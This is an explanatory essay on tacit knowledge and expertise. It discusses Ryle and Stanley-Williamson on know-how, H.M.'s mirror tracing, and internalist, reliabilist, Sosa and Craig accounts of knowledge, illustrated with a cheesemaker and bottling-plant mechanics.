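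Gordon Logan, who supervised the research, went too far in concluding that typists not only don't know much about what they are doing but can't know it, because they never consciously learned it. According to Vanderbilt University, he also remembers that memorising the keyboard was one of the first assignments in typing classes when he was a boy. Like Polanyi's cyclist, the typists can do something without being able to say how, but the layout they rely on is printed on the keys, and they can learn it by looking down.

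What people can report also depends on what they are doing at the time. *Do you know where your fingers have been?* (2010) describes an experiment in which skilled typists judged the direction from one letter to another on the keyboard. Some imagined the keyboard, some could look at it, and some typed the pair of letters first. Those who only imagined it were slower and made larger errors than the other two groups. The resident may likewise give the wrong height for her light switch while sitting in an office, but get it right when she stands in the doorway and reaches.

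The resident's belief about the stair has better support than mere exposure, so these studies do not vindicate the sceptic's slogan. The sceptic can still reasonably cite them against the admirer, who tends to treat long familiarity as proof of knowledge. Standing on the stair would test whether the resident is right about it.

### Is the resident an expert?

It would be odd to call her an expert because she knows about the stair and the drawer. Anyone who moved in would know about both within a month, and expertise is supposed to put someone well above most others in the same kind of work. Her knowledge also does not generalise, so she would have to start again if she moved house.

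Some researchers use "expert" more broadly, to describe how someone performs a task. *Typing expertise in a large student population* concludes that the vast majority of university students probably type using the same kinds of mental processes as experts, and that people can acquire typing skill just by using computers. The vast majority cannot be experts in the comparative sense, because they cannot all be well above most of the others. The resident is likewise an expert at finding her light switch only in the broader sense.

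The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known defence of local knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He thought his contemporaries overrated scientific knowledge, meaning knowledge of general rules, and looked down on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by finding cargo for steamers that would otherwise sail empty or half full. The shipper needs to know which ship has room this week, and he can't learn that from a textbook.

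Hayek was arguing about who should make economic decisions. He held that practically everyone has some advantage over everyone else in knowledge of this kind, so a central planner could not do without them. That is a good reason to consult the resident before rewiring her house, but not to call her an expert, because practically everyone has such an advantage somewhere.

Still, some people whose knowledge is mostly local clearly are experts. A harbour pilot guides arriving ships through one channel, and much of what he knows about its shoals and currents would be useless in another port. Knowledge can therefore fail to generalise and still count as expertise. But the pilot has to bring in ships of different sizes, in different winds and tides, and someone who had merely lived beside the harbour for as long could not do that. A better reason to deny that the resident is an expert is that anyone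 in her position would soon know the same things. A school caretaker falls somewhere in between, because any teacher eventually learns which classroom is cold, but few could work out why the boiler keeps losing pressure.

Counting the unwritten things people know is therefore a bad way to measure their expertise. The resident knows a great many but is not an expert. The pilot would still be an expert if every shoal he knew were on the chart. If the caretaker spends a week writing down everything he can about the boiler, he will have much less unwritten knowledge but be at least as good with boilers as before. And if readiness to answer counts as knowledge, there is no limit to the number of unwritten things any of them knows.

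After thirty years at the dairy, the cheesemaker certainly knows things that are in no manual, such as which door sticks and which tap drips. The admirer is right about that, but her claim was about making cheese. To support it, she needs to show that some of what the cheesemaker knows makes the cheese better, and that another competent cheesemaker would not have picked it up in a month.

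## Is a skill a kind of knowledge?

A cheesemaker can tell when the curd is ready by pressing it with a finger, and can then cut it cleanly. A sceptic can accept that she has this skill and still doubt that she has any unwritten knowledge, but only if a skill is not a kind of knowledge.

Philosophers approach the question by distinguishing know-how from know-that. Knowing how to swim is know-how, and knowing that Turin is in Italy is know-that. "Intellectualists" hold that know-how is a kind of know-that, so that knowing how to swim consists in knowing some fact about swimming. "Anti-intellectualists" deny this. Know-how is not quite the same as skill, since a person can know how to make risotto without being skilled at it, but most of the arguments apply to both.

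### Ryle's chess player

The modern debate began with the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who set out his case in a lecture in November 1945 and developed it in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). In the published lecture, *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) attacked the view that people act intelligently only by first considering some truth or rule and then applying it. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. A further maxim about when to use the others would not help, since he could misapply that one too.

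Ryle took a second example from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion, but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this and adds it to the premises, but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. He could accept any number of such statements without ever drawing the conclusion. Ryle inferred that knowing a rule of inference means being able to draw the conclusion, not having an extra piece of information.

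His most famous argument generalises the point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* notes that people disagree about how to reconstruct it, but one version runs as follows:

1. To do something intelligently, a person must use her knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do it is knowing some fact.
3. To use her knowledge of a fact, she must first consider that fact.
4. Considering a fact is itself something that people do intelligently or stupidly.
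5. So before she can consider the fact intelligently, she must consider a second fact, about how to consider the first, and before that a third, and so on without end.
6. She can therefore never begin.

People obviously do begin, so one of the first four steps must be false. Ryle rejected the second, which is the intellectualist's claim.

The usual reply is to reject the third premise. The philosopher Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that someone leaving a room may turn the knob and push automatically. She knows that this opens the door and acts on that knowledge without considering it. If people can use a fact in this way, the regress does not start.

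Ryle's defenders can restate the argument without step 3. They can say that people apply facts well or badly, as the chess player shows, so a person must know how to apply a fact before she can use it. Intellectualists answer that applying a fact is often not a separate act. A driver who knows that the light is red just brakes. They add that the same requirement would be a problem for Ryle, because if using know-that requires further know-how, using know-how would seem to require it too.

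This reply seems to save intellectualism from the regress. Ryle did refute the idea that skilled people silently consult a rule before every move, and some scholars think that was his only aim. But he said he hoped he had proved that know-how is not reducible to know-that, and the regress doesn't prove it. The chess player example is harder to answer, because he has all the facts anyone can give him and still can't play.

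The regress also applies to manuals. Hertzberg (2023) observes in *Acting Automatically* that anyone following assembly instructions has to know what a screwdriver is and how to use it. A second set of instructions could explain screwdrivers, but the reader would need to be able to follow those too. Every document therefore relies on some skill that its reader already has. This doesn't show that any particular skill is impossible to write down, since a competent reader already knows and can do a great deal.

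### Knowing a way to do it

For half a century most philosophers sided with Ryle. Then Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argued that know-how is "simply a species of knowledge-that". Part of their case comes from grammar. To know where the piano is, Marie must know a fact that answers "Where is the piano?". "Marie knows how to play the piano" has the same form, so it should mean that she knows a fact that answers "How could I play the piano?". She doesn't need to know every answer, just as someone who knows only one recipe for pasta still knows how to make pasta.

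Other languages make this argument less convincing. French speakers say *Marie sait nager*, literally "Marie knows to swim", with no word for "how". Russian has a verb for this kind of knowing, and that verb never introduces a question or a that-clause. Intellectualists have replies, but English grammar is in any case weak evidence about swimmers' minds.

The theory also has to deal with an obvious objection. Suppose a swimming instructor points to a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes her, and she is right. He now knows, of a certain way of swimming, that it is a way for him to swim, but he would still sink. Stanley and Williamson therefore added a condition:

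A person knows how to do something if and only if, for some way of doing it, she knows that this is a way for her to do it, and she thinks of that way under a "practical mode of presentation".

A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about a thing. Suppose a shopper glances at a security monitor, sees a woman whose handbag is open, and thinks, "That woman's bag is open." A moment later she realises that she is looking at herself, and closes the bag. Her first thought was already about her own bag, but she acted only once she thought of it as hers. Stanley and Williamson suggest that people can also think of a way of acting under different modes of presentation. A beginner thinks of a way of swimming as "what that person is doing", while a swimmer thinks of it under a practical mode of presentation, which is connected with being able to swim that way.

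Critics find this obscure. People understand fairly well what it is to think of oneself as "me", but it is hard to say what it is to think of a stroke in a practical way, other than knowing how to do it. If it is nothing more than that, the definition is circular, as John Koethe worried in 2002. Glick argues in *Practical modes of presentation* (2015) that the notion does not solve the problem about the beginner.

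Stanley tried another solution in a later book. He distinguished what the beginner could do after training from what he could do in his present physical state, and held that know-how requires knowledge of the second kind. In a counterexample from Glick, Mary loses her memory of how to swim, although her body is unchanged. She watches a recording of herself swimming the day before and learns that she can swim like that in her present state, but she would still drown if she tried. The example is slightly odd, because we have to suppose that Mary is still able to swim even though she would drown. But it suggests that more facts about the swimmer's body won't turn the beginner's knowledge into a swimmer's.

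The most developed defence comes from Carlotta Pavese, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry on know-how. In 2015 she compared practical ways of thinking to computer programs. A program breaks a task down into the smallest operations that a particular machine can execute. Similarly, a child who can add but not multiply cannot follow the instruction "multiply six by four", but she can reach the same answer by following "add six and six, then add six, then add six again", because she can already perform each step. On Pavese's account, a person thinks of a task practically when she represents it through instructions that break it down entirely into such steps.

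This is an improvement because it explains why someone who thinks of a task practically can do it. It also brings intellectualism closer to Ryle's view, because the explanation ends in elementary operations that a person can simply perform, and her ability to perform them does not consist in knowing any further fact.

### The coach, the pianist and the light bulb

Both sides test their theories on cases in which someone seems to have knowledge without ability, or ability without knowledge. Stanley and Williamson describe a ski instructor who knows how to do a certain jump, and can explain it to her pupils, but can't do it herself. If this description is right, know-how is not an ability. Anti-intellectualists reply that she knows how skiers in general do the jump, but not how to do it herself. The phrase "knows how to do the jump" can mean either, so the case doesn't settle much. An instructor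 who has never managed the jump also differs from one who did it for years before she hurt her knee.

A better case for the intellectualist is a pianist who loses her arms in a car accident. She can no longer play, but it is natural to say that she still knows how. Anti-intellectualists such as Alva Noë say that she keeps her general ability to play and loses only the ability to exercise it in her present circumstances, like a swimmer in a desert. But the swimmer only needs water, whereas the pianist has lost part of the body she played with. Her "general ability" therefore has to be something about her mind or her training that would let her play if she had arms. She may have such an ability, but it is no longer obvious that it differs from knowledge.

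The philosopher Katherine Hawley showed in 2003 that ability is not enough for know-how either. In her example, Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks that smoking will do it. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but whenever Susie smokes she absent-mindedly taps on the packet, and the tapping annoys him. She can annoy Joe whenever she tries, but she doesn't know how to annoy him, because she is wrong about which of her actions does it. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts this. So if the cheesemaker's cheese were good only because of something in the dairy's water, her success would not show know-how.

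In Yuri Cath's case of the lucky light bulb, Charlie has never seen the end of a light bulb or the inside of a fitting. He looks up how to change a bulb in *The Idiot's Guide to Everyday Jobs* and understands the instructions perfectly. They are correct, but the disgruntled author has filled the rest of the book with misleading ones, so Charlie is extremely lucky to have read a page that is right. As in Gettier's examples, his true belief seems to fall short of knowledge, but Cath thinks he does know how to change a bulb. If so, a person can have know-how despite a kind of luck that rules out know-that, which means the two are different. Cath also argues for this difference from justification and from belief.

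Stanley answers that people also tolerate luck when they talk about knowing the answers to other kinds of questions. If a teacher hands out notes with the names of cities and only one says "Vienna", it can seem right to say that the child who has it knows the capital of Austria. But many people would say the child merely has the right answer, and an experiment on judgements about know-how and luck gave mixed results.

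The case is also less decisive than it looks. Charlie was lucky to find the right page, but once he has read it, his success with each bulb is not luck. This may be why it sounds right to say that he knows how. When his first bulb lights up, he gains his own evidence that the method works, so from then on he probably has the know-that as well. The disagreement is about the few minutes between reading the page and screwing in the bulb. Charlie learned from a document alone, and both sides accept that people pick up some know-how by reading.

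The two sides have moved closer together since 2001. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few theorists now identify know-how with bare ability, and recent intellectualists, including Pavese and Cath, accept that know-how and ability go together. Some philosophers reverse Stanley and Williamson's approach and explain know-that as a kind of ability, such as the ability to answer questions correctly. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, suggests that neither side has won because a theory of know-how has to do justice to both skill and rationality, and these demands are hard to reconcile.

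### H.M. and the star in the mirror

Brain injuries offer evidence that doesn't depend on what sounds right to say. Surgeons treated a man known as H.M. for severe epilepsy by removing tissue from both sides of his brain, including the hippocampus. Afterwards he forgot new events almost as soon as they happened. The psychologist Brenda Milner (1962) asked him to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, though each day he had no memory of having done the task before.

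Many psychologists concluded that the brain stores skills separately from facts. In *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, Bzdak (2008) uses amnesia as a counterexample to Stanley and Williamson's view that know-how is a kind of factual knowledge. If H.M., who had amnesia, kept the know-how overnight but lost the facts, then know-how can hardly consist in knowing facts.

Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, reply that H.M. was given spoken instructions every time and needed them, even though he forgot having used them. They cite a 2010 experiment by Shumita Roy and Norman Park, who gave amnesic patients unfamiliar tools that nobody could work out without being told what they were for. The patients handled the tools better from day to day, but only if someone explained the tools again each day. A person who needs that explanation every day is not skilled at using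 the tool, even if their handling of it improves.

The reply shows that H.M. needed facts to do the task. It doesn't explain why he improved, because hearing the same instructions again on the third day would not make his tracing better than on the first. Stanley and Krakauer accept this and attribute the improvement to "motor acuity", which means that practice makes movements smoother and less variable, much as it can make the eye better at judging the angle of a line. In their view, skill combines this acuity, which is not knowledge, with a growing stock of facts about what to do.

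The evidence from H.M. counts against the view that skill is only knowledge of facts in the everyday sense. Pavese could still say that the processes controlling movement represent the task practically, but this would be knowledge of facts only in a stretched sense, since H.M. had no idea that he had learned anything. His case also doesn't show that skill is independent of facts. Stanley and Krakauer plausibly suggest that healthy people who practised with Roy and Park's tools would eventually do better than the patients, because some would notice, for example, that a particular posture helped. A coach could tell the next learner about the posture or write it down.

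### Does a cyclist lack knowledge or training?

Polanyi stated his steering rule for cyclists in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966). The physicist Gunther Wertheim derives a similar one in *Bicycle stability in no-hands riding* (2007):

R = v² / (g sin A)

R is the radius of the curve, v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and A is the angle of lean. A cyclist moving at five metres per second and leaning five degrees needs a curve with a radius of about 29 metres.

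A child on a bicycle cannot use this formula, because she cannot measure her lean to the nearest degree and do the sum before she falls. The formula also gives the path the bicycle should follow, but not what she should do with her hands and hips to keep it there. The sociologist Harry Collins remarked that no human could ride by the formula but that a robot with much faster reactions might, and concluded that this part of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that what a robot can do has no bearing on what a human cyclist knows or how she knows it. That is right about the cyclist, but the robot does matter to the question of what can be written down. If a machine could balance by using the formula, then the formula contains enough information for balancing, and the child lacks a body that can use it in time.

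The difference between information and training is clearer with an unusual bicycle. ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don’t Know Know-How* describes an expert cyclist called Destin, whose friends gave him a bicycle with a gear that turned the front wheel the opposite way from the handlebars. A cyclist needs no other information about how it differs from an ordinary bicycle, yet neither Destin nor anyone else could ride it. He practised every day for eight months before he could balance on it. By then he could no longer ride a normal bicycle, although he regained the ability in about 15 minutes.

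This is one man's story and not an experiment, but it is hard to explain as a lack of facts. Destin could hardly have forgotten which way ordinary handlebars turn a wheel during those eight months. His ability to ride each bicycle came and went, though he knew the relevant facts throughout. An intellectualist can say that he lacked a practical grasp of the facts, but months of training gave him that grasp, and telling him more facts would not have.

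Readers of manuals probably lack bodily training when the skill is cycling or mirror drawing, and perhaps when it is typing, but this can't be true of every skill. Ryle's chess player can move the pieces. He lacks the judgement to see which of his maxims applies, so it wouldn't help him if somebody else moved the pieces for him. The cheesemaker's skill seems to include both bodily training and judgement, since she needs a practised hand to cut the curd cleanly and has to judge what its feel means to decide when to cut.

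### What this means for unwritten skill

If Ryle is right, the cheesemaker's skill is a separate kind of knowledge, and a manual can describe it without containing it. He did not think such knowledge was mysterious. He wrote that experts can only show what they know, but also that it is always possible in principle to state why someone tends to succeed. People have extracted principles from good cooks and put them in cookery books. Ryle called such rules "banisters for toddlers", because they help learners but experts no longer need them. So a Rylean should expect a good manual to help an apprentice but still leave her with a lot of practice to do.

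Intellectualists would say that the cheesemaker knows facts, but that words alone do not convey them. Stanley's example is a punch-drunk boxer who can't describe how he fights left-handers, but can swing his fists and say, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." What he says is true, and he knows it, but a reader of the words alone learns nothing. She would learn more from a film. Pavese's account suggests that how much a reader can learn from a document depends on what she can already do. Charlie could learn to change a bulb from a page because he could already grip and twist. A manual for cutting curd would work equally well for someone who could already perform each of its steps, including recognising when the curd feels right.

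Stanley and Williamson (2017) later took a different view of skill itself. In *Skill*, they treat it as a disposition to gain knowledge, which would explain how skilled people cope with situations they have never met before. For example, an outfielder in baseball knows where a ball will land through his skill at fielding. On this view, nobody could write down everything the cheesemaker's skill lets her know, because much of it is about milk that has not yet arrived, but somebody might still be able to write down how she finds it out.

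The sceptic will probably say that a skill is an ability and not knowledge. Stanley and Krakauer give him some support, since they say this about motor acuity. But even if the cheesemaker's skill were not knowledge, it would not be a mere idea, because a mere idea can be true or false and an ability to cut curd can't be either. The sceptic also relies on skills himself whenever he asks for a test. Ryle pointed out that people can discover and establish facts well or badly, and someone who can't use a thermometer properly can't check anything the cheesemaker says about temperature. The dairy will also lose her ability when she retires, whether or not it counts as knowledge.

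On all three views, we should expect someone who has only read the manual, however good it is, to cut the curd badly at first. A clumsy first attempt is therefore no evidence that the manual left out something the cheesemaker knows. Much better evidence would be that careful readers still failed after practising on real milk for as long as the cheesemaker's apprentices do, but without her beside them. Researchers have looked for such failures in laboratories, where scientists try to repeat one another's work from published instructions.

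## If writing is not the mark, what separates knowledge from a mere idea?

The sceptic at the dairy is right that an opinion must be more than true to count as knowledge, though he is wrong about documents. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks what must be added to a true belief to make it knowledge. Long, in *Epistemic Justification*, calls this the most important question in the history of epistemology.

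An idea can become knowledge without changing its content, as the driver's hunch about her tyre did when she measured the pressure. An idea may also be true before anyone tests it, as hers was.

The case of two mechanics at a bottling plant is harder to judge than that of a leaking tyre. Ines rests a hand on a machine, listens for a few seconds and says which part she thinks is failing. When her colleagues open the machine, she turns out to be right about 19 times in 20, but she can't explain how she does it. Victor has a theory that nearly all faults begin with heat, and he explains it so well that visitors take notes. He is right about 12 times in 20, which is normal for the plant. Most people would rather ask Ines, but philosophers disagree about whether she knows what is wrong with the machine, and about why she does or doesn't.

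### Norman and the President

Internalists hold that a person knows something only if she has good enough reasons for it and can become aware of them by reflecting. Externalists deny this. The American philosopher Laurence BonJour argued for internalism in 1980 with a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* quotes in full. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects. He has no evidence for or against clairvoyance in general, or about whether he has the power himself. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City.

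BonJour thought Norman's belief was still unjustified because, as far as Norman could tell, he had no way of knowing where the President was. Hendricks (2020), in *The Subject's Perspective Objection to Externalism and Why It Fails*, quotes BonJour's suggestion that Norman should class the belief as "an unfounded hunch" and give it up. If BonJour is right, a person can be perfectly reliable and still not know.

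Ines can't explain her hunches either, but for years she has watched her colleagues open machines and find what she predicted. She can say, "I don't know how I tell, but I'm nearly always right about these machines." That is a good reason to believe her diagnosis, although it is a fact about her and not about the machine.

Star (2008), in *Moral Knowledge, Epistemic Externalism, and Intuitionism*, makes the same point about the chicken-sexer. In this thought experiment, a worker sorts newly hatched chicks into males and females almost without error. He believes that he goes by sight, but he actually goes by smell. Externalists often cite the story because he seems to know that a chick is male even though he is wrong about how he can tell. Star says that it doesn't matter whether real chicken-sexers work like this. He objects that the worker does have a reason to trust himself, because his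 employers keep him on and tell him that he is nearly always right. To remove that reason, we have to imagine people who sort chicks for years without ever hearing how they did.

Ines would be in that position if she left each diagnosis on a slip of paper at the end of the night shift and never learned what the day shift found. An internalist would then say she doesn't know which part is failing. If the foreman showed her the results one morning, she could start to know that night, by judging the same way as before.

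Internalists need not require people to put their reasons into words. *Internalism Defended* quotes a definition from BonJour that requires the knower to have mental access to whatever justifies her belief, which is not the same as being able to describe it. A roughness in the sound that Ines can hear but has no word for could justify her belief. Nor does being able to explain a belief guarantee good reasons for it. If Victor made up the heat theory and has ignored his own mistakes, he has poor reasons for his diagnoses. If he learned it from a respected teacher and nobody has ever counted his mistakes, many internalists would call his beliefs justified even if the theory is false. When he then named the right part by coincidence, he would be much like Gettier's Smith, with good reasons and a true belief but no knowledge.

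### Does Norman prove anything?

Externalists have answered BonJour with cases that support the opposite conclusion. In *Radical Externalism*, Srinivasan describes Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent who has dinner at a friend's house. The friend's father is polite and generous, but Nour leaves convinced that he is racist against Arabs. She can't recall anything he did that would show it. He is in fact racist, and she has unconsciously picked up on subtle cues. Srinivasan thinks that Nour knows he is racist and that her belief is justified, even though Nour, like Norman, can't see what supports it.

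Nour seems to know when Norman doesn't, and Srinivasan's explanation is that Nour is responding to an environment of oppressive ideology. Schwarz doubts that this is the whole explanation, and imagines a host who is not racist but has Asperger's, which shows only in subtle behaviour. If a guest could know about the Asperger's in the same way, ideology would not explain the difference. Hendricks's simpler explanation is that readers distrust abilities humans don't have. His example is Norma, who grows up alone in the wild and meets other people for the first time at 18. She immediately believes that one of them looks concerned. She has never tested her ability to read faces and doesn't know she has it, but Hendricks expects many readers to count her belief as justified.

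Nagel (2012), in *Knowledge and Reliability*, gives a more useful diagnosis by separating having a thought from accepting it. She uses Keith Lehrer's story of Mr Truetemp, in which a surgeon secretly puts a device in Truetemp's head that gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature. He is slightly puzzled by these thoughts but accepts them without ever looking at a thermometer. The device is reliable, but someone who accepts whatever odd thoughts come to mind will usually go wrong. Nagel argues that readers naturally imagine Truetemp as such a person, so he doesn't form his beliefs reliably and his case is no objection to theories based on reliability. BonJour and Lehrer could insist that their characters accept only the accurate thoughts, but Nagel replies that, although such unselfconscious thinking is possible, readers are bad at imagining it and so can't judge it well.

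The distinction between having a hunch and accepting it also matters outside thought experiments. Ines may have excellent hunches about bearings and worthless ones about wiring, and feel equally sure of both. If she acts on all of them, her way of forming beliefs is less reliable than her ear for bearings. The Norman case is fairly weak evidence for internalism, since we have to judge a faculty that nobody has.

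### Reliable over which cases?

The best-known externalist theory comes from Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). He compared belief-forming processes that people approve of, such as perception, memory and good reasoning, with ones they don't, such as wishful thinking and "mere hunch or guesswork". The approved processes mostly produce true beliefs, while the others often produce false ones. So he proposed that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs.

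A reliable process can still make mistakes, and Goldman thought that our ordinary standards do not specify exactly how reliable it must be. The believer also does not have to be able to defend the belief. Someone may have learned a fact from excellent evidence that she has since forgotten. She cannot explain how she knows it, but Goldman held that her belief is still justified.

This theory favors Ines. Goldman lists hunches among the faulty processes only because they are so often wrong, and hers aren't. Victor may reason flawlessly from the claim that heat causes nearly all faults, but this justifies his diagnosis only if a reliable process led him to that claim. Goldman saw that even perfect reasoning can lead to false conclusions if it starts from false premises, so he required that reasoning usually yield truths when its premises are true, and that the premises themselves be justified.

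It is hard to specify which process a person has used. Goldman noticed this "generality problem" himself, and Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, made it the main objection to his theory. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. She has used her eyesight, which is fairly reliable. She has also judged the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window, which people generally do badly because most solid obstructions are opaque. Both descriptions fit the same event, and so do endless others. Reliability is a tendency, so it belongs to types of process rather than to single events, and the theory has to specify which type counts.

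Suppose that Ines says on a Tuesday that the main bearing of a capping machine is failing. The machine arrived three weeks ago. The plant has kept full records, and they give these figures:

| Class of judgements | Share that are right |
|---|---|
| Any mechanic, any fault, by sound and touch | 60% |
| Ines, any fault, by sound and touch | 95% |
| Ines, bearings in capping machines | 99% |
| Ines, machines less than a month old | 55% |
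| Ines, this bearing, this Tuesday | 100% or 0% |

Her judgement belongs to every one of these classes. Using the top row would count her colleagues' mistakes against her, while using the bottom row would make every lucky guess the product of a perfectly reliable process. In the rows between them, her reliability ranges from barely better than a coin toss to almost infallible.

Conee and Feldman insist that a reliabilist must choose the class by some general principle. Picking whichever class gives the intuitive answer is like saying that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, then deciding after each race which type was suitable. They also rule out the class of "beliefs based on adequate evidence", because using it means no longer explaining justification by reliability. They considered everyday categories, scientific ones and ones that shift with the context, and judged the prospects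 for a solution "worse than bleak". Philosophers have since proposed several solutions, but according to the online philosophy archive PhilArchive, it is still unclear whether any works.

This is a serious problem for a theory meant to settle whether Ines's belief is justified, no matter who is asking. It is more manageable for a foreman deciding whether to stop the capping machine. He can check the records to see whether she does worse with new machines, and he can ignore Tuesdays if she does equally well every day of the week. He may still have too few cases to go on, since the plant rarely buys a capping machine. But the problem shows that "Ines is right 95 per cent of the time" is incomplete until somebody says what she is right about.

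A good record over a sensible class of cases can also mislead. Adler (2005) imagines a factory inspector, Smith, who plays video games instead of looking at the widgets. Only about three widgets in 1,000 are faulty, so he can pass them all and be right more often than his careful colleague Jones. He offers to bet on his verdict whenever they disagree. The manager is unimpressed, because Smith would give the same verdict whatever the widget was like. If 19 in 20 faults at the bottling plant were worn bearings, someone who always said "bearing" would match Ines's record.

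### The archer

The idle inspector has no ability that explains his success. Ernest Sosa, an American philosopher, built a theory of knowledge around that missing ability in *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007). He compared a belief to an archer's shot, which we can judge in three ways:

1. It is accurate if it hits the target.
2. It is adroit if it shows the archer's skill.
3. It is apt if it is accurate because it is adroit.

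Sosa held that a belief, like a shot, can be accurate and adroit without being apt. In his example, a gust of wind blows a skilful archer's arrow off course and a second gust blows it back, so that it hits the target. The archer shot well, but that isn't why the arrow hit the target. As Pritchard explains, a belief that is "accurate because adroit" is apt and so qualifies as knowledge.

On this account, Ines knows that the bearing is failing if she is right because her hand and ear have picked up the fault. Her record alone doesn't show this, because she may have been going by the operators, who look glum when a machine has been giving trouble. She would still have a skill, but it would be in reading operators, and it would fail on a machine whose operator had started that morning. Her colleagues could find out which she relies on by changing one thing at a time, such as asking her to wear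 ear defenders or thick gloves, or sending the operator out of the room.

Victor is right as often as other mechanics, presumably because he has the same training and experience. When that competence leads him to the right part, he knows which part is failing. The heat theory would be something he adds afterwards, and his colleagues could check this by seeing whether he did any worse without it.

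In the 3:16 interview *the virtue epistemologist*, Sosa contrasts competitive archery with hunting. A competitor has little choice about which shots to take, but a hunter must judge which ones are worth the risk. Ines is more like the hunter if she keeps quiet about machines she is unsure of. Her record then depends partly on knowing when to speak, which is a different competence from hearing a worn bearing. To separate the two, somebody would have to ask her about every machine.

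The word "because" is a weak point in Sosa's account, since success usually has several causes. The archer also needed a sound bow and a target that stayed put. *Epistemic Explanations*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of one of Sosa's later books, quotes him as saying that an achievement reaches its end "sufficiently through competence", which leaves open how much is sufficient. The generality problem also returns in a new form. A good archer can hit the target in a breeze but not in a gale, so anyone who calls her competent has to say in which conditions. Still, the account explains what is wrong with the idle inspector, which a count of his correct verdicts cannot do.

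It also partly accommodates BonJour's worry. Sosa distinguishes "animal knowledge", which is simply apt belief, from "reflective knowledge", which also requires a competent grasp of the fact that one's belief is apt. Ines could have animal knowledge on the first day she was right for the right reason, but reflective knowledge only after she had seen enough machines opened. Sosa often deals with long disputes this way. *Sosa's bi-level virtue epistemology* quotes his remark, about a different debate, that each rival view has probably grasped some aspect of a many-sided truth.

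### Whom should the apprentice ask?

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), the British philosopher Edward Craig asked why people would have a concept of knowledge at all. He imagined a small community whose members depend on one another for information. Some members are better placed than others to find out a given thing. Someone up a tree, for example, is more likely to see a tiger coming. The others need a way to pick out the people worth asking, and Craig proposed that the concept of knowledge exists to identify these good informants.

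The person asking can't choose an informant by checking whether the answer is true, because if she could check, she wouldn't need to ask. She has to rely on a sign that she can detect and that goes with being right. An apprentice at the bottling plant can use Ines's record this way once he has seen or heard about it. On his first morning, though, he will probably ask Victor, because Victor sounds like someone who knows. Fluency is a reasonable sign, since people who understand something can often explain it, but at this plant it leads the apprentice to the wrong person. Craig's proposal therefore raises the problem of how someone without the knowledge can recognise someone who has it, which the other accounts leave aside.

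Craig also distinguished informants from mere sources of information. If Ines's dog whined whenever a bearing was about to fail, the mechanics could learn of the coming failure from the dog, but it would not be telling them anything. Ines would also be only a source if she winced at a failing machine without forming any view about it. Craig used the distinction to explain why knowledge requires belief. Radford's quiz contestant Albert, who gave the right date for Queen Elizabeth's death but thought he was guessing, would be only a source if he had no belief about the date. Somebody who knew that Albert had once learned such dates could rely on his answers, even though Albert couldn't vouch for them.

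An obvious objection is that people can know things without being useful informants. A thief knows where he hid the money and won't say. Craig answers that the concept has outgrown its original purpose. People want to recommend informants to others, and to say who would have been worth asking in other circumstances, so they stopped tying the word to what one inquirer needs or can detect. This seems right for the thief. It also means that Ines could have known about bearings before anyone noticed her record, although nobody would yet have had a reason to say so.

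Craig's story about origins is speculative, but it explains why the rival theories are all fairly plausible. People who want a good informant do well to look for someone with a reliable method, and often for someone with good reasons. Each theory describes a feature that good informants usually have, and the theories have different implications only for unusual people, such as clairvoyants and Ines.

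### What would an observer check?

All four accounts require a link between a person's thought and the truth, and a lucky guess lacks that link. The accounts differ over what the link is and whether the person must be able to recognize it.

| Account | Must the knower see the link? | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Internalism | Yes | What reasons she has, and whether they are good ones |
| Reliabilism | No | Her track record over a stated class of cases |
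| Sosa's competence account | Not for animal knowledge | Whether she stays accurate when conditions change, and fails when she loses the cues she is supposed to be using |
| Craig's informant account | No, but others need some sign of it | Whether people can pick her out, and whether the sign they use goes with being right |

The checks are not equally useful when the person works by feel. Asking for reasons favours Victor, at least until somebody asks what supports the heat theory. Speaking well helps less with a track record, but a record can overstate the skill of anyone who has easy cases or always gives the most common answer. Changing the conditions takes the most effort and is the most informative check, because it can show whether Ines's correct answers come from what she hears and feels or from something else. An observer who can't do that should at least compare her record with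 the score somebody would get by naming the most common fault every time. Without a record, her confidence is weak evidence, since experienced people in some fields have been confident and wrong for decades.

At the dairy, timing the milk would show whether the cheesemaker is right about how long it takes to set, but not whether she judges this from the milk or from the clock. To find that out, the sceptic could ask her how long milk from another herd will take, without telling her when the cows were milked.

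## What happens when people try to repeat expert work from documents alone?

The documents-only test is the most direct way to find out whether written instructions, such as a cheesemaking manual, leave something out. Competent outsiders get everything that exists in writing but have no contact with the experts, and an observer checks whether they succeed.

For a fair test, the cheesemaker has to write down everything she can, and add films or samples where words are not enough. The dairy's owner then needs two groups of people who are equally competent at similar work, such as making a different cheese. One group learns from these materials alone, and the other works beside the cheesemaker. Both groups need the same milk and equipment as she uses, and as much practice as an apprentice gets.

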